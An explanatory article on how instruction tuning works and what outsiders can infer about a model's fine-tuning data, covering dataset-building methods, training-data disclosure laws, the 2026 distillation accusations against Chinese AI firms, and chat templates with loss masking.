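# Reconstructing how a language model was fine-tuned from its outputs

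## What is instruction tuning, and what can an outsider see of it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. A model with only this training is called a *base model*. Instruction tuning is the further training that turns it into an assistant. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a good response, and adjusts the model until it produces similar responses. These pairs influence the assistant's tone, its refusals and a fair amount of its skill. Most companies that sell assistants do not publish this data, so researchers have tried to infer it from how the models behave.

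### From base model to assistant

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the developer gives the model the beginning of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its calculations) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, many facts and the conventions of most kinds of writing. The procedure does not reward it for answering questions. In *What is instruction tuning?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann gives the example of the prompt "teach me how to bake bread". A base model might continue with "in a home oven", which completes the sentence correctly but doesn't help the user.

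Instruction tuning, often called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, still trains the model to predict text, but the text is now a set of *prompt-response pairs*, each with a request and the answer the model should learn to give. A fixed pattern of markers, called the chat template, separates the user's words from the assistant's. After training on enough of these pairs, the model answers the bread prompt with advice about baking bread.

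An instruction-tuned model may write a good bread recipe even if none of its training pairs mention bread. When Google researchers built FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model, they found that training on more kinds of task improved its performance on unseen tasks. They also trained versions on the same tasks without the instructions. Bergmann reports that the version with instructions was over 18% more accurate on unseen tasks than the version trained on only inputs and outputs. This ability to generalize is the main reason to do instruction tuning. It also makes the training data harder to infer, because a good bread recipe is weak evidence that the developer included bread recipes.

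Developers usually follow instruction tuning with *preference training*, which uses many human comparisons of responses to make the preferred kind more probable. For example, the tuned model might write two recipes, one with quantities and an oven temperature and one without, and a rater might prefer the more detailed one. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses the comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score *r*. In the usual formulation, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of one point corresponds to a chance of about 73%. The tuned model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the instruction-tuned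 model. Other methods train on the comparisons directly, without a reward model.

Reinforcement learning can also work without human ratings when a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code that must pass tests. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its downloadable gpt-oss models on coding, mathematics and science problems, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

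*Post-training* is all the training done after the base model, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate written answers, which someone could in principle recover. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and the dataset consists of prompts and a way to score the answers, so there may be no written response to recover.

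### Log-probability

Much of the work on hidden training data relies on one measurement. The probability that a model gives to a whole reply is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. These products become extremely small, so researchers take logarithms and add. For a prompt *x* and a reply of three tokens:

log p(y₁ y₂ y₃ | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

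The invented figures below show how a base model and its instruction-tuned descendant might compare on a reply to the bread prompt that starts "Mix the flour". All logarithms are natural.

| Token | Base model: probability | Base model: log | Tuned model: probability | Tuned model: log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| the | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| flour | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
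| All three | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.1 | −2.30 |

A log-probability closer to zero means the text is more likely. The tuned model assigns this opening a hundred times the probability that the base model does. Most of the gap comes from the word "Mix", because tuning taught the model to begin a recipe instead of finishing the user's sentence. Both models give "the" a similarly high probability after "Mix", so that word adds little to the gap. The base model serves as a *reference model*, an earlier or related model used to subtract what the two models have in common.

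Someone without log-probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting how often each reply appears. This works for short replies but not long ones. An opening with probability 0.1 should appear about ten times in a hundred samples, but a particular reply of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a chance of roughly one in 10^15, and nobody can sample that often.

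### Levels of access

What an outsider can measure therefore depends on what the developer has opened up.

| Access | What it permits | Where it is found |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sending prompts and reading replies | Consumer chatbots and many closed models offered to programmers |
| Text with log-probabilities | Also reading the log-probability of each token in a reply, usually with a few alternatives | Some closed models, at the developer's discretion |
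| Open weights | Also scoring any text, and changing or removing the chat template | Models whose parameters anyone can download, such as gpt-oss |
| Open weights with the base model | Also measuring what post-training changed | Families released in both forms, such as Meta's Llama 2 |

Strictly, "from outputs alone" means from text, with or without log-probabilities, but many published results on this subject need more. Several methods need to score a text of the investigator's choosing. That usually takes open weights, because services that return log-probabilities generally do so only for text the model has just written. Closed services also control the template and insert the markers themselves, and a user cannot send the model an unfinished or empty turn. Even an investigator who has the weights may not have the base model. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss only in its post-trained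 form.

The company behind a closed product may put hidden instructions before the user's message and filter the reply afterwards. A habit that looks like the result of training may therefore come from the instructions or the filter, which the company can change at any time.

### The inverse problem

A developer fine-tunes a base model on a dataset, using a method that includes settings such as the number of passes over the data. The process also involves some randomness. The resulting model defines a probability for every possible reply to every possible prompt. An outsider sees a finite number of those replies and tries to infer the dataset and method from them. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, and this one has no unique solution because many datasets lead to nearly the same behaviour. A developer could reword a tenth of the examples or swap one set of arithmetic exercises for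 another, and no realistic number of prompts would reveal the difference. A small dataset used for several passes may also be hard to tell from a larger one used for a single pass.

Bayes' rule makes the limit precise:

P(D, M | outputs) ∝ P(outputs | D, M) × P(D, M)

The last term is what the investigator believed beforehand. If two datasets make the observed outputs equally probable, the outputs don't change the odds between them, however many there are. The evidence is sometimes much stronger, as when a model recites three paragraphs of an obscure document word for word. Very few training histories that lack the document could explain this. A serious difficulty is that the model may have been trained on it in pre-training rather than fine-tuning. Outputs therefore narrow the possibilities, sometimes a great deal, but don't identify a single training history.

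How far the possibilities narrow depends on which of four things one is trying to find out, and published claims often fail to distinguish them. The first is the individual examples, such as the exact wording of a prompt-response pair about bread. The second is who or what wrote the responses, which could be paid writers, users or another company's model. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. The third is the number of examples and the proportions of code, mathematics, chat and other material. The fourth is the method, such as whether the developer used instruction tuning alone or followed it with reinforcement learning. Finding out one of these reveals little about the others. A person could extract a hundred genuine examples without learning whether the set held ten thousand or ten million.

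### What developers disclose

Disclosure affects the last term of Bayes' rule, because the more a developer publishes, the fewer candidates there are to begin with. Releases fall roughly into closed, open-weight and fully open. With a closed model, the public can use the service and read whatever the company chooses to publish about it. An open-weight release adds the parameters, but often little information about the data. In the gpt-oss model card, for example, OpenAI gives the number of layers, the parameter counts, the computing time (2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the larger model) and a detailed description of the chat format, but describes the post-training data as covering "a wide range of problems from coding, math, science, and more".

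Fully open releases include the training data. The standard example is OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. The institute publishes OLMo's weights, pre-training text, post-training examples and code. An investigator can therefore test a reconstruction method on OLMo without looking at the post-training examples, then check the results against them.

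Since 2025, the EU's AI Act has obliged providers of general-purpose AI models, including closed developers, to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies this to every stage of training, explicitly including alignment and fine-tuning. A provider that trained on synthetic data must name any model on the market whose outputs it used, and give some information about any unreleased ones. It only has to give a narrative description of data from human labellers it commissioned.

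The Commission deliberately chose not to require exact quantities. Providers need not reveal the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. These bands are too wide to reveal a fine-tuning set. One with 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each comes to 50 million tokens, or one part in 200,000 of a 10-trillion-token corpus. A provider has to list a public dataset individually only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind used in training. For a model trained on a trillion tokens of public text, that threshold is 30 billion tokens, far more than any ordinary instruction dataset. The form is more informative about companies that fine-tune somebody else's model and become its legal provider, because they report only the data they used for the modification.

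OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) partly identifies the sources of the training data. It lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data, and adds that unnamed internal and third-party models may have produced examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. It also mentions professionals who created data resembling real office work. The summary contains no figures for any part of post-training and no samples of the data, and an outsider could not tell from it how much of the assistant's behaviour came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning.

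Providers were slow to publish these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found four, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. The duty to publish had applied to new models since August 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before the duty began have until August 2027. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries by 7 August 2026 and gave most of them a C for transparency. The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since counted 80 summaries and also lists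 46 models that appear to need one but lack it, including gpt-oss, which came out three days after the duty took effect. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's equivalent, AB 2013, requires less on the points relevant here. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3110*, training includes fine-tuning, so the "high-level summary" of datasets that developers must post also covers instruction data. This requirement has applied since 1 January 2026 to systems released from 2022 onwards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, analysing the bill before it passed, said developers would have to state whether they used synthetic data but could choose whether to explain its purpose.

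Developers have taken "high-level" literally. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers synthetic data in one sentence, which confirms that the company uses it. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, reports that Anthropic's disclosure lists "human preference data" and "safety and adversarial data" as categories. The commentary is critical, but it rates the disclosure the most detailed among its peers on many counts. The disclosure doesn't give a size or a source for either category.

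Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it, but a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). On 18 November, the company asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to reverse that refusal. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), and the law remains in force.

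## Where do the prompts and responses come from?

Companies rarely explain in these disclosures how they collected their prompt-response pairs. Universities, non-profits and a few firms have published theirs, and the same few methods recur. Many of these methods take the prompt and the response from different sources. A developer may pair a question that a person typed into a chatbot with a response that a language model wrote, or use a web article as the response and have a model write a question to match. An outsider who works out where the responses came from may therefore still not know where the prompts came from.

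The best-known public datasets appeared between 2021 and 2023. Their makers documented them well, and developers still use the methods and sometimes the text, though nobody would build a leading assistant from these datasets alone today.

### People who write both sides

OpenAI built InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, on examples that people wrote for the purpose. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the company hired about 40 contractors to write prompts and a good answer to each. The contractors wrote nearly 90% of the about 13,000 prompts in the instruction-tuning set, and the rest came from customers' requests. OpenAI never released the dataset.

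In April 2023 the software company Databricks released Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples by its own employees. According to NLP News' *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data*, the employees wrote both instructions and answers for seven kinds of task, including brainstorming, classification and summaries of Wikipedia passages. Databricks allowed commercial use, which was unusual. Most public datasets at the time contained text from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use that text to develop competing models.

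OpenAssistant relied on volunteers, who played the user in some conversations and the assistant in others. They followed detailed written guidelines and also rated each other's messages about 460,000 times. The project produced about 11,000 usable conversations and another 52,000 prompts that had no accepted answer. About 43% of the examples were in English and 31% in Spanish. This mixture depended on who volunteered, and a company would be unlikely to choose it.

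The drawback of human writing is its price. For example, if a writer earns $30 an hour and takes 20 minutes per pair, 13,000 pairs cost $130,000, not including the cost of checking them.

### Older language tasks, rewritten as instructions

Long before chat assistants, researchers had built hundreds of labelled datasets for single tasks such as translation or judging whether a review is positive. These contain inputs and correct outputs but no instructions. To train FLAN, Google researchers wrote ten instruction templates for each task and applied them to 62 English datasets.

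Suppose a dataset contains the review "The crust was burnt and the middle was raw" with the label "negative". One template turns this record into the prompt "Is the following review positive or negative?", followed by the review and the two options, with "negative" as the response. Another template reverses the task, so the prompt is "Write a negative review of a loaf of bread" and the original review is the response. Ten templates, which take a few hours to write, can turn 10,000 records into up to 100,000 examples.

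Super-NaturalInstructions, a crowd-sourced collection from 2022, uses longer instructions. For each task, a contributor wrote a definition, then examples of good and bad answers with an explanation of each. According to NLP News, the collection has 5 million examples in 55 languages. It covers 76 broad types of task, from question answering to spotting grammatical errors.

Old datasets are cheap to reuse, but their correct outputs are often labels or short phrases. A model trained mainly on them gives curt replies because it has learned from few long answers, such as a page of advice. Developers responded by mixing in other material. The 2022 version of FLAN combined the original with Super-NaturalInstructions and other collections, and added dialogue, programming and nine reasoning datasets with worked steps.

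### Logs of real users

Chatbot users produce prompts for free, and these prompts resemble those a new assistant will receive. In early 2023, many ChatGPT users posted their conversations on a site called ShareGPT. The academic team behind the Vicuna model collected about 70,000 of them, converted the web pages to plain formatted text, removed poor conversations and split long ones into segments. Unlike most instruction data of the time, these examples often had several turns, so a model could learn to handle follow-up questions. The users had not agreed to this use, and NLP News points out that they may own the conversations.

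Later collectors asked users for permission first. For WildChat, researchers led by the Allen Institute for AI offered free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their chats published, and gathered about a million conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M, also about a million conversations, comes from a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots. Its responses come from 25 models, so a developer who trains a model on the whole dataset is training it to imitate all 25.

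Vicuna is a case of distillation because the ShareGPT answers it was trained on came from ChatGPT, even though its developers collected them second-hand. Such logs make datasets harder to trace, since a student model that imitates ChatGPT may have learned from answers its developer bought from OpenAI or from conversations that other people had posted online. Developers now often keep only the users' half of a log and have a newer model write new replies. This removes all trace of the old assistant but keeps the users' spelling, interests and half-finished questions.

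### Pairs written by a model

In late 2022, Wang and colleagues published *Self-Instruct*, a method that needs people only at the start. It works as follows.

1. People write 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example.
2. A program picks eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model once there are any, and shows them to a language model, which continues the list with new ones.
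3. The model decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, that is, one with a fixed set of possible answers.
4. For ordinary tasks, the model writes an input if the task needs one and then the output. For classification tasks it chooses the answer first and then writes an input to match.
5. A program discards unsuitable and repetitive results and adds the surviving instructions to the pool. The cycle then starts again.

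Step 4 reverses the order for classification because a model that writes inputs freely tends to produce inputs that mostly belong to one class. If asked for product reviews to classify, it might write nearly all favourable ones, and a student trained on that dataset would learn to answer "positive" every time.

The filter in step 5 compares each new instruction with every instruction in the pool, using a measure called ROUGE-L. The program finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both instructions in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has *L* words and the instructions have *m* and *n* words, the score is

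ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

and the program rejects anything that scores 0.7 or more against an existing instruction. Take "Write a recipe for bread" as the existing one. "Write a short recipe for bread" shares five words with it, scores 10/11, or 0.91, and goes out. "Write a poem about bread" shares three, scores 0.6 and stays. So does "How do I make a loaf?", which scores only 0.18 although it asks for much the same thing as the original. The filter catches repeated wording but is blind to meaning.

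The procedure yielded about 52,000 instructions and 82,000 examples. The team then checked 200 instructions with one example each. In 92% of cases the instruction described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable answers. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3, a base model, and fine-tuned the same model on the results, hence the "self". (NLP News names InstructGPT as the generator, which is a mistake.)

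Stanford researchers adapted the method for Alpaca in March 2023. Their most important change was to have text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that was already instruction-tuned, write the examples, which they used to fine-tune Meta's base model LLaMA. They also simplified the procedure by having text-davinci-003 write 20 instructions per request, producing only one example for each instruction, and no longer treating classification separately. They got 52,000 pairs for under $500, or about a cent each.

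Self-Instruct brought out abilities a model already had, whereas Alpaca used one company's assistant to train another company's base model. Hundreds of projects copied Alpaca's method within months. However, NLP News cites research from May 2023 which found that models tuned on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style, sometimes well enough to fool human raters, but not its factual accuracy.

Other projects soon built on Alpaca. Evol-Instruct used ChatGPT to rewrite Alpaca's instructions to make them harder or more specialised, added answers to the new versions, and repeated this three times to reach 250,000 pairs. Baize took questions from Quora and Stack Overflow and had ChatGPT play both the user and the assistant. With Magpie, a later technique, developers get a chat model to make up the user's message as well. Reuse of Alpaca's data makes it harder to work backwards from a model's behaviour,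 because a typical Alpaca prompt in the model's output could come from Alpaca, from a rewrite of it, or from one of the many mixtures that include either.

### Prompts written backwards from web text

The web contains many passages that would be good responses to prompts nobody wrote. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li and colleagues at Meta, 2023) describes a way to generate those prompts. The team fine-tuned a model on 3,200 human-written prompt-response pairs in reverse, so that it learned to predict the prompt from the response. They then applied this model to 502,000 passages of web text. Given a passage about feeding a sourdough starter, for example, it might write "How do I keep a sourdough starter alive?"

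Many of these pairs were poor, because most web pages do not answer any one question well. The researchers tuned a second model on the original 3,200 pairs and used it to grade each candidate pair on a five-point scale. They kept only the pairs with the top grade, about 42,000, or one in twelve.

Here a person wrote the response, but the prompt is artificial. The response has probably been on the web for years, so a model that reproduces the sourdough page may have learned it in pre-training rather than fine-tuning.

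### Many answers and a filter

All of these methods produce one answer per prompt, good or bad. For mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check, developers now usually sample many answers from a model and keep the ones that pass a check, a method often called *rejection sampling*. The check may compare the answer with a known solution, run software tests on it or use a second model to grade it. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of checker, but rejection sampling also produces a dataset of written answers that another model can be trained to imitate.

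If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* = 0.1 and 16 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 81%, so a model that usually fails can still supply a correct solution to most problems of that difficulty. The method also skews the dataset towards easy problems. Sixteen attempts yield an average of 1.6 correct answers for a problem with *p* = 0.1 and 14.4 for one with *p* = 0.9. A developer who keeps every correct answer therefore gets about nine times as many examples of the easier problem, unless they cap the number per prompt. A correct final answer may also come from faulty reasoning, which most checkers cannot detect.

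Filtering out bad answers may matter less than one would expect. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha and colleagues had Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B answer 75,000 questions 16 times each, for 1.2 million examples. They tried several filters, but none improved the student model significantly, so they kept every answer. Collecting more answers per question did help. QwQ-32B was also a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on tests.

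For agents, which work on tasks by running commands and editing files, a "response" is the whole record of the work. In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang and colleagues planted bugs in real open-source programs, had an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to fix them, and saved runs that ended with the program passing its tests. They trained a smaller model on about 5,000 of these runs.

### One batch, from raw pairs to training set

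Developers discard much of the data they collect, whatever its source. The figures below are invented, but the order of the steps is typical. Simple checks come first so that fewer examples reach the grader, which costs more to run.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pairs | | 100,000 |
| Exact duplicates | 12,000 | 88,000 |
| Near-duplicates | 15,000 | 73,000 |
| Simple rules | 9,000 | 64,000 |
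| Model grader, threshold 4 out of 5 | 21,000 | 43,000 |
| Overlap with benchmarks | 600 | 42,400 |

The program can easily remove exact duplicates by putting every prompt into lower case, stripping the punctuation and keeping one copy of each. User logs contain many exact duplicates, since thousands of people open with "hello". To find near-duplicates, the developer needs a measure of similarity such as ROUGE-L, or an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. "How do I make a loaf?" and "Write a recipe for bread" have similar embeddings. Deduplication also makes the outsider's work harder, because models memorise repeated text most readily.

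The simple rules catch empty answers, answers that break off in mid-sentence and answers in the wrong language. A grader then scores each remaining pair, and its scoring influences the style of the data. If it gives higher scores to long answers with headings, the student will write them, whoever wrote the originals.

Last, the developer removes questions that also appear in public tests, because a model trained on the answers will get a misleadingly high score. The usual method is to look for runs of shared words. For its 2024 Tülu 3 models, the Allen Institute compared runs of eight tokens and flagged a training example if the shared runs covered more than half of a test question. If a test question has 30 tokens and a training prompt repeats 18 of them in a row, the overlap is 60% and the prompt is removed. This method misses a reworded question that shares no run of eight tokens with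 the original.

### OLMo 3, a fully documented release

The Allen Institute published OLMo 3 in November 2025. The instruction set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, Dolci Think SFT, has about 2.27 million examples and draws on most of the methods above. About 750,000 are mathematics problems from the OpenThoughts collection. About 470,000 more are Python problems, for which the institute sampled up to 16 answers each from QwQ-32B and kept those that passed tests written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. WildChat supplied about 83,000 prompts and OpenAssistant fewer than 7,000. The institute kept these users' questions and had a reasoning model write new answers. Fewer than 300 examples teach the model its own name and maker.

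People thus write almost none of the responses now, though they still write some of the prompts. Much of this change is due to reasoning data. Few people would write several thousand words of trial and error before answering a geometry question, but QwQ-32B can do so cheaply.

The institute discarded reasoning that never reached an answer or repeated itself at length. It also removed responses that mentioned other AI developers and, because its main teachers were Chinese models, reasoning that lapsed into Chinese or reflected Chinese political positions. The obvious slips that could identify a teacher are therefore gone.

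### Harvesting from rival models

Alibaba and DeepSeek publish QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 under licences that let others use the outputs to build models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models under terms that forbid customers to build competitors with the outputs. In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of doing this with Claude's outputs on a very large scale.

Anthropic made the first accusation in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which covered more than 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June it wrote to US senators about Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). In September it published much larger figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

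| Accusation | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Main data sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | Reasoning, grading, rewritten answers on censored topics |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | Coding by agents, tool use |
| June | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | April to June | Claude's capabilities in general |
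| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Reasoning |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Coding sessions |

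The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping months and can't be added together. An exchange is also not the same thing as a training example. Over ten days in June, Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu, but most of them cleaned up reasoning that the company had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude write tasks, judge other models' answers and filter data. In the February case, DeepSeek used Claude partly to score answers for reinforcement learning, which produces grades rather than text for a student model to imitate. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a commentary in Interconnects, describes most distillation as fairly benign work of this sort, in which a developer uses many tokens to refine existing data into a few good examples. It adds that a laboratory without its own training process for some skill may gain a lot from a quick round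 of data collection, but that the gain may be slight in other cases.

Some of the prompts came from the companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, passed off the answers as those of its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek reportedly did the same with certain programming requests. Xiaomi reportedly replayed saved sessions to Claude without showing users the results. SenseTime, which was also accused, bought transcripts from data vendors.

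All this evidence concerns how the text was collected. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, payment and timing patterns, and in some cases matches with the public profiles of a laboratory's staff. Other companies confirmed some of the activity. Outsiders cannot inspect these records, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and cites distillation in arguing for export controls on chips. The records seem to be good evidence that the companies collected Claude's text in bulk. They are weaker evidence of what remained in a finished dataset after filtering, although Anthropic states that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

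The US government made the same accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. According to the agencies, the companies had taken billions of tokens in total from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The data included legal work and creative writing (DeepSeek), customer-service dialogue (Alibaba) and coding by agents (StepFun). Z.AI alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, according to Stan's (2026) summary, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

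In their advisory, the agencies say that DeepSeek distilled data from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek has released several models under those names, and most of the 12 American models did not exist when the first ones appeared, so the claim cannot fully apply to the first R1 and V3.

| DeepSeek model | Released | Listed source models that were newly available |
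|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1, first versions | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; Claude Sonnet 4, by six days |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, by about two weeks |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names OpenAI used. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Either way, the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous, could have learned only from the OpenAI models on the list. Three of the listed models came out after mid-2025, so the agencies' dates don't fit their list. The claim makes sense only if "R1 and V3" includes later updates and the harvesting went on longer than stated.

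The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from the V3 technical report, where DeepSeek said it covered only the final training run and not earlier research or experiments on data.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded when the trade site TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. A day after the advisory appeared, a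 spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, said that American companies use distillation too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the allegations (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This reply defends the technique in general but does not settle whether the exchanges took place.

Meanwhile the American companies have made the most valuable text harder to get. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that distillers were extracting around 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The company now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and blocks attempts to obtain the full version. It has also banned tens of thousands of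 accounts.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student trained on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while a student trained on summaries solved 71.8%. The student trained on summaries still did well, but without its score before training, we can't tell how much of its performance came from training on Claude's output.

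OpenAI has also made its models' hidden reasoning harder to extract. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an effort since early July to extract that reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, one kind of extraction worked 54% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and, by November, 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. Hiding it also prevents outside investigators from comparing a teacher's full reasoning with that of a suspected student.

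## How is a prompt-response pair formatted, and what traces does the format leave?

Before training, software joins each prompt and response into one text, adds markers to show who is speaking, and flags the tokens the model should learn to produce. Developers do this in different ways, and some of the differences show in the finished model's behaviour.

### One pair in three states

Take the question "Which flour for bread?" and the answer "Strong white flour". Many datasets store such a pair in the three fields that Alpaca made popular:

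| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| instruction | Which flour for bread? |
| input | (empty) |
| output | Strong white flour |

The input field holds any material the instruction refers to, such as a recipe to correct. The layout is still in use. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) converted all its sources to it and trained a small Brazilian Portuguese model on 291,223 examples. The main alternative is a list of messages, each with a role and some content. Here the question would have the role "user" and the answer the role "assistant". A longer conversation needs only more messages, whereas Alpaca's fields fit a single exchange.

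The second state is text wrapped in a chat template. Alpaca's template uses ordinary words, with a sentence to introduce the instruction and headings for the instruction and the response. Most newer templates use special tokens, which are vocabulary items reserved for structure. In ChatML, the version used by Alibaba's Qwen models, each turn consists of an opening marker, the speaker's role, the text and a closing marker. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) sets out the templates of five models. Qwen, Llama and Phi each have their own special tokens, Mistral puts bracketed tags around the user's text, and an early DeepSeek chat model uses the plain words "User" and "Assistant".

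Finally, the tokenizer cuts this text into tokens, and the training program adds a *mask*, which is 1 for tokens that count towards the loss and 0 for the rest. The loss is the number that training is designed to reduce. The probabilities below are invented, and each marker appears as a single token for simplicity.

| Token | Mask | Probability | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| (opens the user's turn) | 0 | none | none |
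| Which | 0 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| flour | 0 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| for | 0 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| bread | 0 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| ? | 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| (closes the turn) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| (opens the assistant's turn) | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Strong | 1 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| white | 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| flour | 1 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| (closes the turn) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

If *m_t* is the mask for token *t*, the loss is

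L = − Σ m_t log p(token t | earlier tokens) / Σ m_t

Only the last four rows count, so the loss is (1.39 + 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.69) / 4, or 0.75. If the mask were 1 in every row, the loss would be 20.03 / 11, or 1.82, and 85% of the total would come from the user's turn, which the assistant never has to write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for masking, which is that training on prompts wastes effort and may cause the model to memorise them.

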